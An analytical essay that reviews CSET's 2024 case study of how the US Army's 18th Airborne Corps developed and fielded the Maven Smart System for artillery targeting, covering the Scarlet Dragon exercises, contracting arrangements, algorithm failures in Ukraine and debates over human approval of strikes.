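# How the 18th Airborne Corps fielded the Maven Smart System: CSET's 2024 case study and its lessons for military AI

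## The report, the system and the problem the corps set out to solve

The Maven Smart System (MSS) is software that US forces use to find targets and send strike requests through the chain of command for approval. It puts data from satellites, drones and other sensors on one map and runs image-recognition algorithms on the images. The 18th Airborne Corps, the Army headquarters in North Carolina that commands the service's rapid-deployment divisions, began testing the software in 2020 in a series of exercises called Scarlet Dragon. Within about two years, it had become central to how the corps picks artillery targets.

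*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), published by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research centre at Georgetown University, examines what it took to build the Maven Smart System for Scarlet Dragon. Probasco calls the work "perhaps more of an organizational feat than a technical one" and credits leaders who protected the effort, engineers who sat beside the soldiers, contracts that left room to change direction, and companies that sometimes worked at a loss. The technology mattered chiefly because it was mature enough to use. By her account, the corps needed roughly 20 people in its targeting cell (the staff who find, check and assign targets for a commander) to match a cell of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war. If she is right about the causes, other units could make similar gains with existing software, but the Pentagon's own habits are a large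 part of what prevents them from doing so.

### From drone video to artillery

Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Project Maven in April 2017. His memo, the Department of Defense's *Establishment of an Algorithmic Warfare Cross-Functional Team (Project Maven)* (2017), set up a team under the Pentagon's intelligence chief. The team's first task was to supply computer vision, software that recognises objects in pictures, for the drone video that analysts were watching in the campaign against Islamic State. If that went well, the team would move on to "other defense intelligence mission areas". The plan for expansion was limited to intelligence work and did not mention artillery.

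Marine Colonel Drew Cukor, who ran the team, described it in the same terms that summer. He said algorithms would look for 38 classes of object, and he hoped that one analyst would eventually do two or three times as much work. AI "will not be selecting a target" any time soon, he said in the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*. The first algorithms went to Somalia before the end of 2017, but special operators there found them useless and disconnected them, according to Kraus's (2026) *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of a book on the project's history.

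Maven turned to artillery when it changed partners within the Army. The Army had at first assigned a military intelligence brigade as Maven's main contact. Cukor found more interest at the 18th Airborne Corps, from General Michael "Erik" Kurilla and from Colonel Joe O'Callaghan, a field artilleryman who became the corps's AI fires officer. ("Fires" is the military word for artillery, missiles and air-dropped weapons.) Attention and money followed, which Probasco notes hurt the intelligence community's plans for the funds. In its summary of the study, CSET treats this as one of the main lessons, saying that leaders began with intelligence needs, saw a better opportunity and were wise to take it.

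Katrina Manson, the Bloomberg reporter who wrote the history that Kraus reviewed, gives a different account. Manson (2026), in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare [Book excerpt]*, writes that Cukor and his backers "always intended to use AI for much more than surveillance" and wanted from the outset to target people and objects with it. The two accounts can be reconciled, because Probasco also records that Cukor had written about joining intelligence to operations before he reached the Pentagon. After 2017 the declared purpose, the Army partner and the destination of the money changed, but Cukor's own aim probably changed very little. The case may therefore be less a lesson in staying open to surprises than an example of a determined officer who knew what he wanted and had arrangements loose enough to let him achieve it.

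### The project, the platform and the exercises

People often use "Maven" for both Project Maven and the Maven Smart System (MSS). *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, distinguishes the two. Project Maven is the wider programme, and much of its work is on detection algorithms. MSS is the platform that displays those algorithms' detections alongside many other feeds.

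Before Maven had its own platform, users saw its detections in whatever video viewer they already had. Cukor wanted a single digital map on which an operator could click a dot to get its coordinates, which Manson calls "a kind of Google Earth for war" in *Inside the Pentagon’s AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson 2026). According to Manson in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix 2026), Cukor took the idea to Palantir, a data-analysis company, after Google let its Maven contract lapse, and Palantir built a pilot over about six months in competition with other firms.

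The corps put the platform to use in an exercise series called Scarlet Dragon. The series began in 2020 as a table-top exercise in the basement of the corps's headquarters and by late 2025 ran three times a year, according to St Clair (2025), in *Scarlet Dragon links military, industry to test artificial intelligence for warfighters*. Each exercise brings soldiers together with developers, technicians and testers. They start with basic simulations and work up to firing live rounds at practice targets, so the same event trains the unit and tests the software.

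In a simple early trial on a summer evening in 2020, a program scanned satellite images, suggested a decommissioned tank as a target and prompted the soldiers to confirm it. Once they had, the system sent a message to a rocket launcher, according to a Bloomberg Businessweek article excerpted in OODA Loop's *AI Warfare Becomes Real for US Military With Project Maven* (2024). The process was slow at first. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports figures from Brigadier General John Cogbill, the corps's deputy commander. He said the "digital target pass" took 743 minutes in the first Scarlet Dragon, which used an inflatable tank and a Marine launcher, and less than one minute by August 2024. It is unclear how much of the searching and checking he counted as part of the pass.

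### One target, from search to damage check

Probasco lists the steps the exercises rehearse: find a possible target, identify it, locate it, filter out unlawful targets, prioritize the rest, assign each to a firing unit, and fire. Analysts then examine the damage. Without MSS, she writes, the process is manual and prone to error from collecting the data to granting permission. She does not compare old and new practice step by step. Later accounts of the software supply much of that comparison, though some features they describe may be newer than the version she studied.

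At the finding step, analysts used to search imagery by eye, and there was far more of it than they could review. In 2022 the chief technology officer of Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS that one person would need 85 years to review a single day of the firm's images. MSS runs the algorithms first and highlights the images an analyst should check. At the identification step, which analysts used to do entirely themselves, the software proposes a label, such as a type of vehicle, and an analyst accepts or rejects it.

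To locate and corroborate a target, staff had to pull evidence from systems that did not connect, and sometimes from printouts made at terminals in different places. Cukor has said that people spent 97 percent of their time gathering data and 3 percent analysing it. This is a veteran's estimate, not a measurement, but it explains why he cared so much about the map. MSS shows the detection on the map, with other sensors' views of the same spot in the same interface.

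The software does least at the legal filter. Probasco includes the step in the exercises but attributes no legal judgement to any algorithm. MSS adds information, since its map also shows the positions of friendly forces and, according to CSIS, data on civilian populations. Staff still have to decide whether a strike would be lawful, and they may have to do so more often because the earlier steps now go faster.

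Setting priorities depends on everyone working from the same list. Air-strike planners, who follow a separate and slower process, still build their target lists in spreadsheets and slides. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) warn in *Beyond Targeting* that mismatched versions of such files can lead to strikes on civilians or friendly troops. MSS replaces the files with one shared record that moves from the analysts to the officers who choose targets.

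People once matched weapons to targets by hand when assigning a target to a unit. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, recalled in March 2026 that getting from detection to strike had involved "about eight or nine systems", with people moving detections from one to the next. MSS can now rank the available units and aircraft by measures such as distance and time to strike, and the user picks one. For firing, it connects to the Army's existing artillery command software. Once a person has approved the strike, MSS sends the target data and the order to the chosen unit, so nobody has to retype them. After the strike, the request returns to the analysts, who check the damage and store their assessment in the same system.

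Computer vision does the first two of these jobs. Most of the others rely mainly on shared records, messages and a common map, which any large delivery company would recognise. This is good support for Probasco's thesis, because such software is useful only when many offices agree to share their data and follow one workflow, which is hard to achieve in a military bureaucracy.

### Satellite pictures, and who may see them

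Army rockets reach well beyond what soldiers on the ground can see, so planners need images from above. Drones can supply them, but an enemy with modern defences can shoot drones down or jam them. Satellites are harder to stop, but the staffs who coordinate fires had no easy access to commercial or military satellite imagery, and the Army had complained for years about how slowly the intelligence agencies delivered it. Colonel Molly Solsbury, the corps's chief data officer, said in Breaking Defense's *Army, NRO Pioneer Direct Sat Imagery Downlink In 'Scarlet Dragon'* (2021) that sensing tended to be the slowest part of the chain.

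The fourth Scarlet Dragon, in October 2021, aimed to shorten that delay. Two companies, Maxar and BlackSky, sent images directly to Army terminals. The exercise also used radar satellites, which can capture images through cloud and at night. The planners had learned from the previous exercise, in June, that they were training too little with radar images and limited bandwidth. Wasserbly (2021) reported in *US Army's ‘Scarlet Dragon' project aims to use AI, satellites for targeting* that Maven's software also had to change, because its designers had built it for aerial video.

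Probasco presents direct access to satellite data as a feature of MSS, citing a Breaking Defense story that called it "a Holy Grail for the Army". That story was about the downlink. The National Reconnaissance Office, the intelligence agency that runs US spy satellites and buys commercial imagery for the government, had worked with the companies to make the link possible. MSS made the pictures usable once they arrived, but getting them quickly required the agency's cooperation, so a little of the credit Probasco gives the software here belongs to the organisational work.

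Because users share a single map, MSS restricts the data and changes the display according to each user's role and clearance. Analysts and artillery officers can work from the same map with different tools, and an ally can see the parts that the United States has agreed to release. Probasco credits this feature with helping NATO members to join a Scarlet Dragon exercise in 2023.

### Decision support and autonomous weapons

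MSS is a decision-support system that gathers and presents information and moves requests along, while people make the decisions. Under the Pentagon's policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09, a weapon counts as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no further action from its operator. This definition comes from a January 2023 update and appears in DefenseScoop's *Pentagon updates guidance for development, fielding and employment of autonomous weapon systems* (2023). The Congressional Research Service explains that the definitions depend mainly on the human operator's role and much less on the machine's sophistication. MSS is not an autonomous weapon by that test because it sends fire orders only "upon human approval", as Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write.

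"Decision support" accurately describes who holds the authority, but it is harder to tell how much thought goes into each approval. Kraus repeats one officer's description of agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." General Chris Donahue, who commanded the corps after Kurilla, agreed wholeheartedly that Maven was a weapons system and expected that all of it would eventually become automated. The directive's test is whether a person steps in, and it sets no minimum for how long that person looks or what they must know beyond what the screen shows. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* makes the related complaint that the definitions concentrate on the weapon, while AI increasingly shapes the steps before and after the shot. The White House has since ordered the Pentagon to review the directive within 90 days.

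### How the study was made

Probasco's team interviewed current and former members of the corps, officials from the Pentagon's intelligence office and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024. In June 2023 the team also watched operators and engineers work on the next version of the system at one development exercise. Other sources were press reports, public contract records and company data from Crunchbase, a commercial database. CSET did the work with the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory under a memorandum of understanding with the corps, which shared data from MSS and let the team into training events. Probasco leaves quotations from the interviews unattributed to protect the interviewees, and omits the details of the system because US forces still use it in operations.

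Few outsiders get that close, and the access makes the study a good source on how the work was done. It is a weaker source on why the work succeeded, since the team studied only one unit, chosen as a success. Without a similar unit that tried and failed, nobody can tell which of the favourable conditions were necessary. Many of the interviewees had built or bought the system, and O'Callaghan, whom Probasco praises most warmly, sat for several of the interviews. Probasco's partner institution, the Applied Physics Laboratory, also had earlier ties to the project. According to Kraus, Cukor had worked with the laboratory in 2018 on a platform for displaying Maven's data, before Palantir's prototype largely won out.

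The contract records are the easiest part of the evidence for an outsider to check. Some interviewees thought as many as 70 companies had contributed to MSS, but Probasco could confirm only 21 from the records and several interviews.

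## Developing the system with its users: leaders, exercises and 90-day cycles

### Officers who could also work the contracts

Robert Work's 2017 memo gave Project Maven a budget and a protector near the top of the Pentagon. Work had commanded a Marine artillery battalion and later served as under secretary of the Navy, so he knew both artillery and budget disputes. Probasco treats such protection as a precondition for the corps's later work, because officers who sign contracts quickly and cross organisational lines meet resistance. She recommends that senior leaders clear administrative hurdles for these officers and explain the project's purpose widely.

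The two officers who did most of the work had unusual careers. Cukor was a Marine intelligence officer who had also overseen acquisition officers at Marine Corps Systems Command. Interviewees often credited his acquisition strategy for the pace of experiments, and he credited that earlier job. O'Callaghan enlisted in the Navy before becoming an Army artillery officer. Colleagues told Probasco's team that he understood what AI could and could not do and knew how to move quickly through Army contracting.

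Pentagon leaders already praised "dual-lingual" officers, who understand both military operations and new technology. Probasco adds acquisition as a third language and calls people like Cukor and O'Callaghan "trilingual". An officer who doesn't understand acquisition may know what to build but still have to wait for someone else to find a way to buy it. She recommends that the services train officers in all three fields and give weight to all three in assignments and promotions. She also wants leaders to use exemptions from personnel rules when such an officer is making real progress. Cukor ran Maven from 2017 until late 2021, according to Kraus, which is a long time for a military posting.

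The advice is sensible, but it is based on a few people from one successful project, and failed projects may also have had trilingual officers. Some of what made Cukor effective would also be hard to include in a promotion board's criteria. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor ruled out breaking the law but did not much mind breaking policy, and that his team cut corners wherever it could.

General Kurilla drove the demand, telling his staff in 2020 that he wanted the Army's first "AI-enabled Corps", as his former subordinate Cogbill recalled in Army Times. Probasco writes that Cukor found a willing partner in the corps, whereas Breaking Defense's *Army AI Gets Live Fire Test Next Week*, from February 2021, reported that the corps approached Project Maven as part of an unusual bottom-up initiative. Cukor and the corps probably sought each other out.

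Kurilla also held Cukor and O'Callaghan accountable for the efficiency of targeting rather than for development milestones, such as finishing a planned feature by a set date. This left the team free to depart from its original plan by dropping a feature or trying another approach. Probasco links this flexibility to the same openness that had let Maven move from intelligence to artillery. She recommends holding innovative teams to "measures of effectiveness rather than measures of performance". The commander's choice of measure matters a great deal, though, because efficiency covers speed and staff numbers, and a team could improve both while picking bad targets.

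### Ninety days from goal to exercise

The corps and its contractors worked in a 90-day cycle, following a commercial method called DevSecOps, in which a team develops, secures and operates software continuously. O'Callaghan set a goal, and developers built software to meet it. Soldiers tried the software in an exercise and told the developers what had worked, and the developers revised it for the next round. The project's research contract let O'Callaghan set goals instead of fixed requirements, so the corps did not have to specify software before anyone had used it. Probasco favours the cycle because a scheduled exercise quickly exposes a failed idea, and because the unit can change its own procedures while the software changes.

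At first the exercises took place about every 90 days. Army Times' *Army's 'Scarlet Dragon' uses AI with Navy, Air Force and Marine assets* lists the first four. A test-fire in December 2020 showed that the basic set-up worked. The March 2021 exercise added tasks that crossed land, sea and air, and the June one doubled the number of units and platforms. In October the corps used satellite imagery from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA) to search about 7,200 square kilometres between Virginia and Georgia for simulated targets. The exercise was meant to end with aircraft dropping two bombs, but bad weather prevented it.

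The full exercises later became less frequent. By August 2024 the corps had run at least ten, or about one every four or five months. Smaller development events presumably filled the gaps, and Probasco's team watched one in June 2023. Major Adam Schinder, an Army observer whom she quotes, thought the many events let the corps take on small problems "with less stress" and try things out.

The cycle strained the corps's habits as well as its software. O'Callaghan told Breaking Defense that planners had always worked 24, 48 and 72 hours ahead, and that the software was now too fast for the process that schedules air support. Colonel Solsbury, the corps's chief data officer, told Army Times that brigade staff officers hoarded data and did not see the value of combining it. The corps responded with Project Ridgeway, which aimed to improve the data skills of staff officers and sergeants and included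 a six-week programme with Joint Special Operations Command. Probasco recommends that the Pentagon train operators to work in such cycles and pay operational units to experiment, though Solsbury's complaint suggests that the training may be harder.

### What fell from 743 minutes to one

Cogbill's figures for passing a target digitally, 743 minutes in the first Scarlet Dragon and less than one minute by 2024, are the clearest published result of this repetition. They need some care, first because two early trials are easy to confuse. Cogbill's trial used an inflatable tank and a Marine launcher, and MeriTalk reports that he dated it to December 2020, but Breaking Defense put the start of the series in September 2020. The summer trial, described in a Bloomberg article that OODA Loop reproduced, used a HIMARS, the Army's wheeled rocket launcher, against a decommissioned tank. The article calls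 it the first time American soldiers had struck a target that an AI program had found.

The launcher details are compatible, since the Marines also use HIMARS. The differences over the season and the tank are harder to reconcile. The most likely explanation is that there were two shots, an early trial in the summer and the first live exercise of the series in December, and that the 743 minutes refer to the second.

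The number measures how long target data took to reach the launcher. Differences in when the timing started could not account for so large a drop. But both times come from the new way of working. The 743 minutes were the corps's first attempt with Maven's software, not the time an ordinary staff needed with older tools. The comparison therefore shows how much the corps improved its own system, but not how much faster that system is than the one it replaced.

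It is also unclear when the improvement came. In October 2021 Solsbury said the corps had cut the time from sensor to shooter by nearly 50 percent since the first event, though officials would not disclose the times. If she was measuring the same thing as Cogbill, a pass still took about six hours after four exercises, and the rest of the improvement came later.

Neither time measures whether the target was correct, and Cogbill gave no error rate with either. The first target was an inflatable tank in the open on the corps's own training ground. Armies use inflatable tanks to fool enemy sensors, so in a war a good targeting staff would want to reject the object that counted as a success in the exercise. The weakness of Kurilla's measure is that it also counts a team as more efficient when the team passes wrong targets faster.

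### Engineers and testers in the room

During the exercises, Probasco and her colleagues watched company engineers sit with soldiers and marines, teach them the software and note which features they liked or found frustrating. Palantir's engineers also went with the corps on several deployments abroad. They told her that being close to the users let them make better changes faster. The engineers had an interest in saying so, but leaders in government and industry said the same. Probasco thinks this contact is probably why the interface was easy to use and the workflow matched the corps's existing procedures. She recommends placing engineers with units in exercises and real operations.

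Maven's first deployment, to Somalia in 2017, supports her on this point. Manson told Hendrix that the analysts there gave up on the software because its markings flickered and it marked far too many things. The flickering occurred because the software judged each frame of video separately, finding an object in one frame and missing it in the next. Maven then sent someone who understood the analysts' job to help with their work, and this person persuaded them to try again. Together they settled practical questions that engineers in an office in Virginia could easily have missed, such as whether to mark a person with a box or with a coloured blob that might hide a weapon on the shoulder.

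But users see only the cases in front of them, and vendors have an interest in rating their own algorithms favorably. The project therefore brought in MORSE, a Massachusetts company, to test the software continuously alongside the 90-day cycle. The Army awarded MORSE $44.9 million to test AI and machine-learning algorithms, with work due to end in August 2025, according to an Army notice carried by Defense Daily. Maven does not appear in the notice, so some or all of that money may have paid for other work.

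Even Maven's staff struggled to say how accurate an algorithm was, Manson told The Wire China, partly because they had no baseline for how well people did the same job. Probasco publishes none of MORSE's results. Her recommendations also include little on independent testing beyond a call for a library of "vetted" applications, a surprising gap in a study that presents the testing as part of the method.

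### Bad weather, snow and burnt-out tanks

Soldiers told Probasco's team that changing weather once made an algorithm perform worse. It still worked, but they noticed the decline and went to the developers, who adjusted it for a wider range of conditions. At other times, operators switched algorithms off when they noticed accuracy falling. Probasco regards this as justified scepticism, and it is a healthy sign that soldiers felt free to do it. However, she gives no dates or measurements for these episodes, and both responses depended on someone noticing the problem.

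The war in Ukraine is a better documented case. When Russia invaded in February 2022, the corps sent people to Europe within 48 hours, and they helped US European Command set up a targeting cell to support the Ukrainians. Maven's developers had trained the algorithms largely on desert imagery. According to Manson's interview with The Wire China, the software could not pick out objects in snow or recognise Russian tanks. It also could not tell an intact tank from one with its turret blown off, so it was useless for assessing damage. Detection scores fell to between 10 and 30 percent.

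The team gathered new satellite images, including pictures of the long Russian column on the road to Kyiv, and sent them to the companies to retrain the algorithms. Manson told Bateman that the team called Microsoft, Amazon's cloud division and others and had algorithms retrained overnight. She told The Wire China that the scores recovered but "that took time". Both accounts can be true if each retraining took a night and it took many retrainings to produce a dependable algorithm. Kraus writes that by May, after some early technical trouble, the corps was frequently passing the locations of possible targets to the Ukrainians.

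This was the 90-day cycle sped up for an emergency, and it worked because the users already knew which companies to call. General Donahue, who then commanded the corps, later said of Ukraine that "this became our laboratory", in a New York Times report that the Kyiv Independent summarised. The emergency also exposed a limit of the exercises, which test software only against what the organisers put on the range. After more than a year of Scarlet Dragon, the algorithms still could not recognise the enemy army's main vehicle in European winter weather.

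### Opposition inside the military

The turn to artillery had cost the intelligence offices money, and Probasco found that intelligence and artillery staffs also had different needs and ways of working. Manson told The Wire China that for several years even Maven's internal discussions avoided the word "targeting", although some founders had it in mind throughout. This suggests that intelligence officials who had planned around Maven's declared purpose also had some reason to feel misled.

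Resistance also came from unexpected places. Maven's founders had worried most about China, yet they had enormous difficulty persuading Indo-Pacific Command, the headquarters that would fight a war with China, to use AI at all. Manson thinks existing contracts and rival programmes may have been part of the reason. Cukor expected the military to take 20 years to change.

The soldiers' objection was simpler. "This s--- don't work," one of them said of the early software, and for some time he had a point. Probasco writes that experience overcame these doubts, which is reassuring only if good results persuaded the doubters. In an interview with GZERO Media (2026), Manson described an artillery targeter who also began as a sceptic and ended up accepting one suggestion after another, with little idea of why the machine had flagged them. The corps relies on its soldiers to notice when the software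 needs correcting, and a soldier like that may be slow to notice the next drop in accuracy.

### Whether to send unfinished software to war

Probasco lists mature technology among the conditions for success, which is hard to reconcile with Manson's history. In *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, Manson calls Cukor's decision to push the military to use "minimally tested systems in hot wars" one of his most controversial. Cukor argued that using AI on the battlefield before it was reliable was the only way to improve it, and the only way for a new generation of soldiers to learn how to use it and when to trust it.

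Some of the disagreement comes from the word "mature". Probasco's description fits the maps, databases and cloud computing, which were established commercial products by 2020, but it fits the detection algorithms poorly. O'Callaghan told Breaking Defense in February 2021 that the AI was "ready to fight tonight", but about two months earlier a target had taken more than 12 hours to reach a launcher, and a year after he said this the algorithms failed in the snow.

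Cukor was right that use in the field exposed faults that earlier work had missed, but the record does not show that only war could have exposed them. Anyone planning for a war with Russia could have predicted tanks and snow, and the team could have collected images of them beforehand. Similarly, Maven's staff began gathering pictures of Chinese ships in 2023 to train algorithms before any conflict. Their software learned to recognise a Chinese destroyer, but it still had many problems and needed trials at sea, where spray on a camera lens could make it lose track of a vessel.

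Cukor's argument about trust is weaker. In Somalia, the early release made users lose trust in Maven, and they regained it only with the help of a person working beside them. Scarlet Dragon offered a safer way to get much of what he wanted, since soldiers could fire real rockets using unreliable software without endangering civilians. Cukor later became more cautious. "Let's make sure that we know those flaws as we wield this technology," he told Manson after he had left the military.

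### The exercises since late 2025

Scarlet Dragon has grown beyond artillery. Scarlet Dragon 26-1, in December 2025, tested drones and short-range air defences, and a rocket-launcher unit practised deploying by aircraft while receiving target data through the Maven Smart System. Chief Warrant Officer Sean Benson, an imagery specialist at the corps, told St Clair that it was "not an exercise with defined timelines or deliverables". That is looser than the cycle Probasco described, in which each round had a goal.

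The next exercise began in the week of 30 March 2026. Soldiers tried out commercial data and planned how to sustain combat for more than 14 days, according to Breaking Defense's *Army’s Scarlet Dragon exercise adds commercial data to battlefield data flows* (2026). They found several problems in moving data to and from TITAN, the Army's new ground station for intelligence. After five years of work on passing on target information quickly, reports on ammunition and fuel were still slow. Major Brandon Rose, a corps staff officer, said supply reports could be 18 to 24 hours old, and inaccurate, by the time they reached a corps headquarters.

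The official account has three exercises a year, although Breaking Defense calls the series quarterly. The numbering supports the official account, with 26-1 in December and 26-3 due in September. Each exercise lasts three weeks, one each for integration, validation and execution. Rob Braun, the corps's chief technology officer, called this format a poor recipe for solving long-term problems. "We just keep going in fits and starts," he said in Breaking Defense's *With Joint Innovation Outpost, Army ‘operationalized an acquisition cell’* (2026). Probasco, by contrast, presents the regular exercises as the way to keep development continuous.

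Braun wants companies to work on the corps's problems between exercises and to prove their systems before bringing them to an exercise. In January 2026 the corps opened a building for this at Fort Bragg, the Joint Innovation Outpost, which has its own acquisition staff. In August more than 50 companies met there to work on defences against drones, and soldiers tested the companies' sensors one by one against flying drones (Hocson, 2026, *XVIII Airborne Corps tests counter-UAS tech with industry partners*). The results were meant to help the corps decide which sensors were ready for Scarlet Dragon 26-3 the following month.

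## Contracts, companies and lasting funding

### Who paid, and through which contracts

A traditional defence contract sets out in advance what the product must do, which suits a truck better than software that changes every 90 days. Project Maven used more flexible agreements. According to Probasco, the main one was a broad agency announcement from the Army Research Laboratory, the research contract under which O'Callaghan set his goals. The team also used other transaction agreements, which free both sides from some federal procurement rules, and several kinds of research agreement with companies and intermediaries. Probasco says this flexibility made it easier to change direction and bring in new vendors.

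She also writes that the broad agency announcement accounted for 70 percent of the funding, citing the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. But the figure in GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, from February 2022, describes who paid, not what kind of contract the money went through. An Army official told GAO that Project Maven paid for roughly 70 percent of Scarlet Dragon and that an Army programme called Tactical Radio Application Extension paid for the other 30 percent. Maven sought its proposals together with the Army Research Laboratory, so the announcement's true share may be close to 70 percent, but GAO's figure isn't evidence for that.

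Most of the money came from a Pentagon team, for which the 2021 defence authorisation act provided $250 million. The rest came from an Army radio programme. A unit that hopes to copy the corps would have far less money for experiments without such a sponsor, even if its officers were equally good.

### One integrator, many subcontractors

Even flexible contracts were too slow for the pace the corps wanted, so Maven used a defence contractor, ECS Federal, as its systems integrator, the main contractor that recruits, connects and replaces the other companies on a project. ECS used feedback from soldiers and the programme to look for developers, and it could hire or drop them through subcontracts without the government running a new competition each time. Probasco names Amazon's cloud division, IBM, Microsoft and Raytheon among the companies ECS brought in, and smaller ones such as Clarifai,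 CrowdAI and Black Cape.

The programme sometimes gave rival companies the same task and compared the results. At various times it had two developers working on the user interface, two cloud providers and several suppliers of computer vision. Managers, vendors and soldiers told Probasco's team that they liked this mix of competition and collaboration. Probasco doubts that the Pentagon can make its own contracting fast enough, and recommends that programme managers find a trusted integrator and hold it accountable for recruiting outside firms rather than keeping the work for its own staff.

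The arrangement gives one company much influence over which others can join the program. Between September 2018 and February 2020, Maven and the Army awarded four contracts and one cooperative agreement, which went to a team led by Carnegie Mellon University. ECS won three of the four contracts, according to the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022). The subcontractors competed actively, but most of them reached the government through ECS. The fourth contract went to MORSE, the testing company, so it did not have to depend on ECS for work. This was a useful safeguard because MORSE was testing software that ECS's subcontractors had built.

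Palantir also began as a subcontractor to ECS. It later won a direct contract and became joint main contractor, as the chief supplier of the interface and workflow software. It was harder to replace than the computer-vision companies. The programme could swap one detection algorithm for another that did the same narrow job, and soldiers would see much the same marks on the map. Replacing the interface would have meant moving the shared records and retraining everyone who used them, so the company that won that part of the system was likely to keep it.

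### What the inspectors found

Quick awards to unfamiliar companies invite questions about waste, and in 2022 the Pentagon's inspector general, its internal watchdog, evaluated the Maven team's supervision of its contracts and found that the team had done it well. Officials met the contractors and reviewed the finances every week, and they inspected the algorithms' performance at each round of fielding and testing. The chief of the Maven team, whom the Army's contracting officer had appointed as technical monitor for all the contracts, did much of this work.

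However, the team had not written its methods down. The DoD Office of Inspector General warned that supervision could lapse as the project grew and people left, and that the lessons had so far stayed inside the team. Probasco presents this criticism as encouragement, since the inspectors wanted others to benefit from the methods. But it is also awkward for her argument that other units should repeat what Maven did, because in 2021 much of the knowledge of how to supervise such contracts still depended on a few people.

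Maven's staff responded with written procedures and an acquisition guide, which satisfied the inspectors. A second recommendation, that the Pentagon's acquisition office review the methods for wider use, remained open when the evaluation came out. In 2025 GAO found that the Pentagon was still sharing lessons from its experiments poorly.

Probasco says in an endnote that two inspector general reports "largely confirm the value" of Maven's approach. The 2022 evaluation supports her on contract management, although it checked compliance with the rules and did not assess whether rival vendors produced better software or a better price. The other report, on the Secure Unclassified Network (SUNet), supports her much less.

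ECS originally built SUNet to share information in Afghanistan, Iraq and Libya, then adapted it for Maven. The network has separate virtual areas, called enclaves, where companies, agencies and allies can work on data and software and control who else sees them. A company new to defence could start there without first getting access to the military's classified networks. Probasco credits SUNet with bringing new firms in faster and making it easier for them to decide to join. Industry officials told GAO that the Pentagon's usual procedures could keep out small and unfamiliar companies, a problem that SUNet addressed.

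The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of Cybersecurity Controls on the DoD's Secure Unclassified Network* (2023) credited the office that owned SUNet with assessing each of the network's more than 400 security controls. But the owner could not directly manage the contractor that ran the network, because that job belonged to an official at the Army Research Laboratory. This official also heard from more than a dozen other monitors and gave the owner's reports no priority. The owner could put security work first only by suspending the board that approved changes, which also stopped work for SUNet's users.

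SUNet had no dedicated budget either. It depended on contributions from the organisations that used it, including Project Maven. In fiscal year 2021 it also received $2 million from a pandemic relief law to keep it running, and the inspectors asked the Pentagon to check whether that was a proper use of the money. They warned that SUNet and the work that relied on it could be terminated for failing to meet security requirements. The Army Research Laboratory's director disputed the findings on oversight and funding, but the inspectors did not change them.

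None of this proves that SUNet was a bad idea. The evaluation also cannot confirm that Maven's approach worked, because it did not examine how Maven developed its software. Probasco recommends "solutions akin to SUNet" to help new vendors. The inspectors' findings suggest that a similar network would need a budget and an owner with authority over the contractor, both of which SUNet lacked.

### The companies that could afford to join

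Probasco confirmed 21 companies, though some interviewees suggested there were 70. Some of the gap may come from firms that attended exercises for other military units and never worked on MSS. Of the companies that came up in her research, nearly a quarter had started within the past decade and just under half had fewer than 500 employees. She contrasts them with traditional defence contractors that have tens of thousands of staff and have worked with the Pentagon for 50 to 100 years.

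The contrast is real, but by the same figures, more than three-quarters of the companies were over ten years old and more than half had at least 500 employees. If Probasco calculated the shares from the 21 confirmed firms, about five were young. She describes most of the companies as mid-sized. The coalition did bring in firms that were new to defence, but relatively few of them were start-ups.

Some companies spent their own research funds on improvements for the exercises. Others began work before a contract was final, and a few took part at a loss. Government officials also told Probasco's team that some companies did more than their contracts paid for. A firm with savings or other large customers can keep paying its engineers through several months without contract income, but a young firm may run out of cash. Probasco acknowledges that the need to work without full payment may have kept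 start-ups out. She could learn little from her interviews about how many, since she spoke to people from companies that had joined.

The same limit applies to Probasco's account of why companies took part. Some contractors felt that government staff looked down on them as "dirty contractors" who cared only about money. Probasco answers that companies accepted losses because they believed in the mission or found the technical problems interesting. Their employees were plainly proud of the work. But a company that believes in the mission can also accept a loss on a prototype in the hope of winning a much larger contract later. She does not name the companies that lost money, so readers cannot check whether they later profited from the project.

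Her study also never mentions Google, the best-known company to leave Maven. In 2018 Google employees protested the company's part in the project on ethical grounds, and Google pulled out completely, according to RAND Corporation research that GAO cites. The Pentagon found other vendors, and Google later worked with the Pentagon on less contentious uses of AI, such as helping first responders in natural disasters and diagnosing cancer in service members.

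Including Google's withdrawal from Maven would have complicated the case study's lesson about motives. The withdrawal shows that employees' views of a mission can drive a company away as well as attract it, and that prompt payment and easier network access would not necessarily bring it back. It also supports one of Probasco's points, because Maven survived the loss of a major supplier by turning to others. The project later gave Palantir such a central role that its departure would be much harder to recover from.

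### From experiments to a budget line

In her August 2024 study, Probasco called the system's long-term prospects unclear. NGA, the geospatial intelligence agency, had taken over part of Project Maven as a program of record, an approved acquisition programme with its own line in the Pentagon's multi-year budget. The corps's version of MSS was not a program of record, and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO) partly funded its development. Probasco wanted clear budget commitments so that companies could show investors a future beyond the next demonstration. One of her contacts complained of "experiment/proof of concept fatigue" in industry.

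GAO describes a long-standing gap, often called the valley of death, between research offices that develop a technology and acquisition offices that buy it. Acquisition offices want a more mature product than research offices are willing to pay for, so promising work can go unused. Maven had already faced different delays in 2022. Demarest (2022), in *Pentagon’s Project Maven transition stymied by Congress, official says*, reported on an attempt to divide the project among new owners.

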